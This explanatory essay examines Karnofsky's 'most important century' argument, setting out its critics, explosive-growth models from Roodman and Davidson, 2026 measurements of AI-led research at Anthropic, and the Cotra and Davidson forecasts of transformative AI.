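| Rulers die | Digital people need not age |
| New generations replace old ones | Without deaths, a full population may hardly change |
| Governments cannot control everything | Whoever runs the computers can monitor everyone on them |
| The climate changes or resources run short | Digital people need few resources |
| Governments try to improve things | There may be less left to improve |

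Computers also make it possible to correct errors, so a ruler could store many copies of anything important and use them to undo any change. A virtual world could reset itself whenever a forbidden religion began to spread. Karnofsky found this frightening, though he could imagine good versions, such as permanent protection for human rights.

Not every society would want lock-in, but a free society would have to keep rejecting it, because choosing it even once might be irreversible. If, for illustration, a free society had a 1% chance of locking itself in each century, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100 centuries. This alone suggests that lock-in would come eventually, not that it would come soon. Karnofsky expected it early because digital people might live through an enormous amount of history before 2100.

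Competition between societies might still bring change despite all this technology. Robin Hanson pointed out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that societies would still compete and that even a perfectly controlled society can lose a war. Karnofsky suggested three ways this competition might end. The first developer of PASTA might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead over everyone else, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack.

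Distance makes the first two harder to believe. A reader of *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* pointed out that a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no government could hold the galaxy together in the ordinary way. The settlers who expanded fastest would take most of the territory and then split into many civilisations. Only a power that gained total control before leaving Earth might avoid this.

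Karnofsky answered that competition might also have a predictable result, a galaxy full of aggressive beings who do little except work and fight for resources. If events this century decide whether we get that, lock-in or a future that remains open, the century is still pivotal. But he called his original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", and no technical report supported it. The second meaning of "most important century" depends heavily on this part of the argument, though the first does not.

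### How likely is anyone to live at such a time?

The best-known objection predated the series. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, first posted it online in 2019 and credited Karnofsky among the people who had influenced it. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gave a fuller version, in response to the philosopher Derek Parfit and to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. MacAskill measured how influential a time is by how much expected good a given amount of resources can do if someone spends it directly then instead of investing it.

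Suppose that a trillion trillion people will ever live. If you knew nothing else about yourself, the chance that you were among the million most influential would be

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it would be one in a hundred million. To get from there to one in ten, you would need evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill estimated that a good randomised trial with a typical positive result provides a factor of about three, and the arguments about AI were only informal.

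He also thought the conclusion was "fishy". If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect their reasoning. Current events are easier to notice than distant ones, and people who want more done to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

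His other argument was that an educated European in 1600 who wanted to do good would have achieved more by passing their money on to us, because we know far more about science and have better moral views. Our successors will probably know more than we do, so he argued that we should invest too. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, disputed the first calculation because it assumes that the vast future will definitely happen. People who worry about extinction think it may not. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, then the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least

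0.1 × (1 million ÷ 7.7 billion) ≈ 1 in 77,000.

That is still small, but more than ten trillion times larger than one in a million trillion. The correction supports concern about extinction more than it supports Karnofsky's claim about the whole galaxy, which is true only if the vast future happens.

Karnofsky agreed that any one century of a civilisation lasting billions of years had less than a one in ten million chance of being the most important, and said this came close to his own biggest doubt. He replied that ours is visibly not a typical century. MacAskill accepted part of this. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so today's growth must be a brief exception. He called this the strongest argument on the other side, but added that it does not favour our century over others in the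 next few millennia.

This brings the two much closer together. If the most important century falls within the next 10,000 years, before growth has to slow down, ours is one of 100 candidates and starts with a 1% chance. To reach Karnofsky's 15–30%, the evidence about AI has to favour the claim by a factor of about 17 to 42. That is far less than ten million, but still much more than MacAskill would allow for a good randomised trial.

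The writer Freddie deBoer made a simpler version of the complaint in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). He directed it at the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Yudkowsky, Hanson and many others, but didn't mention Karnofsky. Copernicus taught people not to assume that they live at the centre of the universe, and deBoer wanted them to be equally modest about their place in time. He argued that if humanity lasts 300,000 years, a 100-year life covers only 0.33% of it. He also thought technological progress had slowed sharply since about 1970.

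Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the correct figure was 0.033%, and that even this was the wrong one to use. He argued that inventions come when technology is advancing, whereas asteroids strike at random times. He roughly estimated that about 15% of all technological progress, in proportional terms, had happened within deBoer's lifetime. Alexander counted two past revolutions, as Karnofsky had in 2016, and put the chance of another in one lifetime at about 30%.

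Alexander's estimate is very rough, but he was right that calendar time is a poor guide to when inventions happen. The estimate is some evidence for the kind of change that Karnofsky had called transformative in 2016, but much weaker evidence on whether this century will matter more than every later one.

### A shifting claim and distant galaxies

Some critics within effective altruism complained that Karnofsky never defined "importance" precisely enough to compare two centuries. They also objected that "could be" might mean almost any probability, and that he treated a delay of 100,000 years as a detail although his title was about a single century. They disliked his style too, because repeatedly admitting that his claims sounded crazy could make doubt look like a lack of imagination. And they worried that young readers might enjoy the idea of living at the decisive moment too much to check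 the argument.

Karnofsky partly answers this in his supplement on the two meanings, where he says what would have to happen and gives odds. But he also wrote there that he chose the phrase mainly as a "wake-up call", and that the series would be "importantly right" even if the title turned out to be false. The title is therefore very hard to refute, and the critics were right to object. The separate claims underneath it are easier to test, because anyone can check in 2036 or 2060 whether AI has automated research.

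Another reader questioned whether the argument needed galaxies at all. If AI brought a revolution larger than the industrial one, and later centuries brought more such revolutions, this century might not be the most important, but people should still do almost exactly the same things about AI now. The reader objected that the larger claim gave sceptics something speculative to attack when they already found the forecasts about AI hard to believe. Karnofsky replied that "extraordinarily important century" would not convey how strong his claim was, and that most readers were so far from his view that the bolder phrase would leave them with a more accurate impression.

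Others asked why they should care that growth must end within 10,000 years, and suggested that the question could wait a few thousand. Karnofsky answered in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that far more people will live over the next billions of years than are alive today, and that he counted them all equally. This could matter a great deal to a funder choosing between AI and malaria nets, because it makes the possible loss from an AI catastrophe vastly larger. But someone who thinks AI might kill everyone now alive has reason enough to work on the risk without counting future people, and Karnofsky's own 2016 case had not relied on them.

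### A call to vigilance

Writers who draw attention to a neglected problem usually end by asking readers to act. Karnofsky decided against this in *Call to Vigilance* because he did not know which actions would help and which would do harm. He hoped to share a mixture of urgency, confusion and hesitance. He wrote that the right response to "This could be a billion-dollar company!" is "Woohoo", but that the idea of the most important century made him want to sit down and "somewhat" want to vomit.

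He asked readers to do whatever seemed helpful on almost any view, and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act later, rather than take one quick action and move on. They could learn about AI, science policy or national security, move their careers towards these fields, and meet others who took the subject seriously. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills and interests, because he and his colleagues often needed a particular kind of person and did not know who was available. He did not ask for money, which Open Philanthropy already had.

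This advice is close to MacAskill's, though the two men disagreed about the odds. MacAskill counted recruiting more altruists as a form of investment, along with saving money. Karnofsky also asked people to build up resources for later, but he expected the resources to be needed within decades, while MacAskill was prepared to wait for centuries.

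## Why automated research might make the economy explode

In the 2021 series, Karnofsky used economics to explain why a galaxy-wide civilisation might be decades away instead of many thousands of years. He argued that if AI could do scientific research, it might restart a process that had made the economy grow faster and faster for most of human history. His colleagues David Roodman and Tom Davidson had studied that process.

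### How long can 2% growth last?

People alive today are used to an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argued that such growth is very unusual and, as MacAskill also accepted, has to end. He adapted a calculation from Robin Hanson's blog. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

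Karnofsky then estimated the number of atoms in the galaxy. He took a high figure for the galaxy's mass, treated every atom as hydrogen, the lightest kind, and got about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would have to support more than five economies the size of today's. He assumed that nobody could reach atoms beyond the galaxy in that time.

Some readers objected that an economy produces value, not atoms, so creative people could keep improving life without using more materials. Karnofsky replied in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The objection is reasonable, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But if the population stayed the same, the average person would have to become 3 × 10^70 times richer, and it is hard to say what that could mean. A similar calculation for energy avoids this objection. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, people will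 need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

So today's growth must end within a few thousand years, but the arithmetic doesn't show when or how. Karnofsky described three possible endings: stagnation, in which growth fades away; collapse, in which a catastrophe destroys the economy; and explosion, in which growth speeds up until it hits physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20. The arithmetic is equally consistent with growth fading out gradually over the next 500 years.

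Karnofsky did not think stagnation was the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. Science appears to have accelerated too. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which starts four million years ago, 553 of the 654 pages cover the period after 1500. Karnofsky admitted that books like this probably favour recent events. Past acceleration is also a poor guide to the future unless we know what caused it.

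### People, ideas and the Duplicator

Economists usually explain output by the number of workers, the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and how productively people use them. New ideas raise productivity, and any number of farmers can use a better way of ploughing at once, while only one can use a particular plough. If a country doubles its farmers, land and ploughs, it should produce twice as much food with the ideas it already has, and more than twice as much if it also has better ideas.

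For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive. More people had more ideas, and those ideas helped them produce more food. As this cycle repeated, the population grew and ideas came faster, so growth accelerated.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this by comparing five regions that had been cut off from each other. Their order by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their order by level of technology in 1500. A match like this would happen by chance once in 120 times. But population may not be the reason, because Eurasia, for example, also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

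Around 1880 the loop broke in the richer countries. People had fewer children as they became better off, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. Since then, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year without speeding up.

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky used a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to show what might restore the loop. The machine copies a person instantly, so a company could have as many copies of its best engineer as it could afford, without waiting 20 years for a child to grow up.

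In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year. Every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. By the second year, 110 people each produce 1.05 units, for a total of 115.5. If the flow of ideas rises in proportion to the population, growth increases from 15.5% in the first year to about 38% in the tenth. Karnofsky's spreadsheet soon produced numbers too large for the software. When he let the population grow at a constant rate instead, it ran for about 1,000 simulated years without this problem.

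### What PASTA would have to do

Although nobody can build a Duplicator, anyone with enough computers can copy software. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky described PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) as one or more systems that together can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. This is close to the science condition in his 2016 definition of transformative AI, and neither definition requires every human ability.

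He sketched a deliberately unrealistic way to train it, in which an AI plays a game with moves such as downloading papers and designing experiments, and human judges score the AI on how much it speeds up science. He thought it more likely that companies would train separate systems to write papers, find errors or design factories, and others to manage them. Together, these systems might eventually work without people.

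| | What extra output brings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people, in similar numbers | Roughly steady |
| With PASTA | More AI researchers, who have more ideas | Accelerates again |

Computers in 2021 helped researchers but couldn't come up with all the necessary ideas or arrange their own production, so progress still depended on the number of people, which was growing slowly. PASTA could also run faster than a human brain and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA. Karnofsky thought this would be enough to make the economy explode even if the systems never became cleverer than the people they replaced.

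### An equation that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tested whether the long record of growth really fits this pattern. His basic equation is short. If Y is the output of the world economy, then

dY/dt = sY^(1+B),

where s sets the overall speed and B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B. When B is zero, growth is steady at the rate s. When B is above zero, growth rises with output.

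To find out where this leads, start from an output of Y₀ and integrate:

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time

t = Y₀^(−B) ÷ (sB).

But Y^(−B) is 1 divided by Y^B, so it can reach zero only if Y is infinite. The equation therefore gives a date on which output becomes infinite.

Output could become infinite by a fixed date because each doubling takes less time than the one before. In his technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next two take about 14 and 9 years, and the whole infinite series takes about 63 years.

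Roodman's data ran from 10,000 BCE, when he put world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. To account for events such as plagues and wars, he added random shocks to the equation, using mathematics that economists had developed to price stock options. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. The real one mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a good fit. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side.

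The model fitted some periods badly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, because the industrial revolution had raised output more than the earlier trend implied. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

This recent slowness greatly affects the date of the explosion. Because sY₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and that growth rate. An explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, and leaving out the random shocks, output in the same equation reaches infinity in the late 2060s.

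An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of population figures. They announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman did not expect infinite output either, because energy and materials are limited and inventions take time to spread. His equation treats inventions as reaching everyone instantly. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than most economists assume, and that it might grow or shrink by a very large amount.

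He also pointed out that steady growth is hard to explain. Standard economic models produce it by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, for reasons outside the model. If the models instead assume that richer societies invest more in research, as they do in reality, growth almost never settles into a steady rate. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that extend the last century's growth, but it doesn't make the 2047 date reliable, because the equation doesn't show how the loop would start working again.

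### Davidson's estimate

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100. At that rate it would double every two to three years. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave a good reason to reject Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, which implied growth of this kind.

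Davidson argued that growth of 30% a year seems absurd if you look at the last 150 years in the richest countries, where growth has been steady, but less so if you look at the last 10,000. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500.

On average, economists surveyed about growth up to 2100 expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because the respondents rated their own expertise at about six out of ten, and the organisers had shown them only 20th-century data and had not asked about advanced AI.

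Roodman's equation works only if extra output leads to extra workers, which stopped being true around 1880. Davidson therefore thought nobody should rely on its predictions unless AI can replace human workers. If it can, companies can spend their profits on building more AI workers, and a wide range of ordinary growth models then predict explosive growth.

The historical growth trend gives some support to the claim that PASTA would speed up growth enormously, but it is no evidence that anyone will build PASTA by 2047 or any other date. Karnofsky needed separate forecasts to estimate when PASTA might be built.

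Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three:

0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10.

His overall answer was therefore more than 10%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow. He thought it about 75% likely that recent steady growth came from a rising population that kept adding researchers, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century. The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and found it balanced and thought-provoking.

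Davidson set out to answer whether economics rules out an explosion. His ten per cent estimate undermines the confident view that it does, but is far from a prediction that an explosion will happen. Both probabilities in his calculation were personal judgements, and the models gave him little basis for estimating them.

### Harder ideas and doubtful data

A common objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. For decades the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person has risen at a constant rate. If science needs more and more researchers to make the same progress, adding AI researchers might only keep growth at its current rate.

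Davidson's reply was that AI changes how fast the number of researchers can grow. Suppose output is A × L, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of AI workers, and that people spend a fixed share s of output on building more. The workforce then grows at the rate

(sAL) ÷ L = sA.

In models where AI can do every job, better technology makes the workforce grow faster, so research effort can increase faster than ideas become harder to find. Human populations no longer grow faster as technology improves, so the workforce cannot grow as freely if some jobs still need people.

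Others doubt the ancient figures, because nobody measured the world economy in 10,000 BCE. Roodman's starting figure assumes four million people living on $400 each, and most of the estimated growth in output before 1800 comes from estimated growth in population. He quoted a widely used set of population figures, whose compilers wrote that they hadn't pulled numbers out of the sky, "Well, not often."

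This makes it hard to tell a smooth acceleration from a few sudden jumps. Most studies of very long-run growth that Davidson reviewed describe a single big change around the industrial revolution, and the misfit Roodman found for 1820 supports them. If those studies are right, there is no trend to extend. Davidson answered that anyone who accepts that growth has jumped before should explain why it could not do so again. His answer is a good reason to keep an open mind, but a smooth acceleration would be a much stronger reason to expect an explosion.

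### When AI can do almost everything

Karnofsky thought the weakest point in the series was the difference between automating all of science and automating nearly all of it. He imagined an AI that could do 99% of the work but could not run experiments, or could not get regulators to approve them. The remaining 1% might hold up everything else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials on patients. An AI that does the laboratory research instantly cuts the total from ten years to six, which makes the work about 1.7 times as fast. Making the AI a thousand times cleverer doesn't help further unless it can also shorten the trials. Even a few remaining tasks can limit the speedup if they take up much of the time.

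Davidson discussed a version of this argument by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which one essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. People might keep doing the task because customers prefer a human, as they may with carers. Davidson replied that people might eventually automate every essential task or reorganise their work to avoid the ones that are hard to automate, and that growth could still rise for a while even if they did neither.

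Karnofsky replied that AI need not automate the whole economy. Automating the design and production of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough. The probes could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. These industries could then expand by supplying each other.

This removes carers and lawyers from the problem, but leaves some of the hardest work, such as building chip factories and opening mines. Both involve many physical steps, and a delay in any step can hold up the rest. Karnofsky admitted that he had not shown in detail how AI would do all this. His confidence came partly from long conversations with people he considered well informed, as it had in 2016.

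Regulation, shortages of materials and the time people need to get used to new technology could also slow growth. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some such limit would prevent 30% growth, though he said he had spent very little time on the question. He noted that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018 and that some companies grow by 30%. But China was largely catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

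He also argued that a single country without these restrictions would be enough. Suppose a country with a fifth of the world economy grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. World growth would be only 8.4% at first, but after ten years that country would have over 70% of the world economy, and world growth would be above 22%. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the other countries would keep selling that country chips and minerals and do nothing to stop it.

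Davidson also took seriously the objection that an economy about to explode should show early signs, such as unusually fast growth in some large industry. The economist William Nordhaus had looked for such signs without success. Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely before about 2041, though he thought the rapid growth of machine learning might itself be an early sign.

### How much research AI was doing by 2026

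When Karnofsky wrote about PASTA, nobody had a good measure of how much research AI was doing. Anthropic published one for its own work in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Here "led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did not reach the scale's higher level, at which AI works with no human involvement, on any of the work Anthropic measured. But more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff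 carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. The exact percentage is not very reliable because Anthropic used its own model to grade that model, but the rise since February is too large for small grading errors to explain.

The fact that Claude led 26% of the work doesn't establish how much faster research went. If Claude had done that share instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the percentage reflects working time. Claude also helped with most of the rest, so the real figure could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

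METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, looked at evidence from inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

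The bottlenecks that Karnofsky worried about have appeared in practice. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review began to hold up the work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at deciding which goals to pursue. It was improving at smaller decisions. The Next Web reported that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

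PASTA did not exist in 2026 by Karnofsky's definition, because people still supervised all the research that Anthropic measured and chose most of its direction. AI research is also one of the easier kinds to automate, because most of it happens on computers and an experiment may take only hours. PASTA would have to automate research in biology, engineering and every other field that matters for new technology, as well as the making of its own chips. AI researchers might help by inventing systems that learn those fields much faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for the factories.

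## The forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, 2020 to 2026

Karnofsky's argument about automated research was not very urgent unless such AI was likely to arrive fairly soon. In 2016 he had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, based mostly on conversations with friends that outsiders could not check. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began building a team to put the reasoning in writing.

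Karnofsky called this work "worldview investigations" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. The team would pick debatable beliefs that strongly affected which causes Open Philanthropy funded, study the arguments for and against them, and write up the results. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving by 2036. He wanted outsiders to be able to criticise the reasoning and would consider it a major benefit if they changed the staff's minds.

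The forecast arrival date also affected how fast Open Philanthropy should spend. In 2018 it had decided to hold more money in reserve until it was surer of its priorities. A funder that expects transformative AI in 2030 should spend its reserve much sooner than one that expects it in 2060.

Joe Carlsmith, who had studied philosophy, joined at the start of 2019 and later led the team. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled an early summary of what the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wrote so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers could follow the argument and either accept it or say where it went wrong. Their model was GiveWell's research on mosquito nets, which few donors read in full but anyone can spot-check.

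The work was harder than the researchers expected. No single field covered the questions, so they had to learn large literatures from several fields in which they would never be experts. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reports that the team narrowed its work on AI to the question of timing. By the time of his *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, the team had made public three reports on timing, by Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson.

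### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2015 Muehlhauser had given little weight to forecasts based on the brain's computing power, because estimates of that power differed so much. Carlsmith returned to the question in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many operations (additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions) a second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a person can, given the right software.

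The method he trusted most counts signals between brain cells. A neuron fires brief electrical pulses, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thought a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 and 10^15 × 1 = 10^15

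signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought that learning would probably fit within this range. The brain also has other kinds of signal, but most are slower, rarer or less precise, so he did not expect them to add much.

He compared this with other methods, including one that scales up from the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina does about 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons or another measure, so it would do 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But neural networks that predict the retina's signals more accurately need far more computation, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20.

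Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. These figures differ by a factor of a million, so the evidence from neuroscience leaves the requirement very uncertain. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do up to 10^14 operations a second, so ten of them could reach the central estimate for the surprisingly low price of about $100,000. They would not have been as capable as a person, because nobody had the software. In machine learning, developers get the software by training a system, which takes much more computation than running it.

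### Six biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford them. She called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked people not to post its main charts on social media. She used six comparisons with biology:

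| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a human brain does by the age of 32 | 10^27, later 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples about 32 seconds long | 10^31 |
| Genome | Examples lasting years, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
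| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples about 9 hours long | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples about a year long | 10^38 |
| Evolution | As much as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. Cotra thought this far too low, because existing systems learned much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27. She then raised it again, to 10^28, because some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if the lowest figures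 were right.

For evolution, she multiplied about 10^16 seconds by the number of animals alive at any time and the computation each one does. She based this on tiny worms called nematodes, which are so numerous that their brains together do about as much computing as all human brains. With 10^21 worms doing 10^4 operations a second each, the total is

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41.

Cotra was sceptical of the genome anchor and tested it on a smaller problem. She estimated that, if the anchor were right, a company could spend two or three million dollars to train a system that learns new video games as fast as a person does. People had tried to build such a system, but nobody had succeeded. Training a brain-like network to do this would cost about $200 million, which would explain why no such system existed.

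Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight. They differ in their "horizon", roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether one version does better than another. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. But Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had developed that ability over generations lasting months or years. Training might need equally slow feedback, though developers might speed it up by having people rate each step or by training the system to imitate experts. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

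### From operations to a date

For the medium-horizon anchor, a simplified version of Cotra's calculation multiplies three numbers. The model does 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's. Each example lasts about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. The model has about 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, and needs very roughly one example for each:

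10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^35.

Cotra used ranges instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10^34 operations. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $3 × 10^17, more than 3,000 times the world's annual economic output.

Cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets could make it affordable. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated computation as the key bottleneck, so the forecast depends on how fast these three trends make enough of it affordable. Suppose, with round numbers close to hers, that someone spends $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and that budgets then double every two years. Suppose also that operations per dollar double every two and a half years from 2020, and that better algorithms make each operation 30% more useful every year.

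| | 2025 | 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $720 billion |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^19 |
| Gain from better algorithms since 2020 | 3.7 times | 540 times |
| Total, in operations of 2020 quality | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^34 |

On these assumptions, the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2044, if someone is willing to spend $720 billion on one training run. Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor and combined the results, leaving a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her overall forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

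The anchors are strange, but the date depends on them less than one might expect. In the example, the total grows about 2.4 times a year, so an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about eight years. A wrong growth rate shifts the date more because the error compounds every year.

### Learning from 64 years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately ignored how AI works. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when the field began, who had heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded. He asked how likely this person should think AGI was by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, a stricter standard than transformative AI.

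He started with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66. The chance of 16 more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

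which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this too high, because the rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their very first year. He looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build and chose a first-year chance of 1 in 300 as his central value. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

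1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%,

which agrees with the 4% in his report.

His central estimate was 8%, mainly because calendar years are a poor measure of effort. The number of researchers and the computation behind the largest systems were both growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, the chance rises to 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in computation, it rises to 15%. Davidson gave each of the three versions 30% of the initial weight and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. A simple average gives

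0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 8%.

He also allowed for the possibility that serious research may have started later, and adjusted the weights to account for the failures so far. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%, and his central estimate for 2100 was only 20%.

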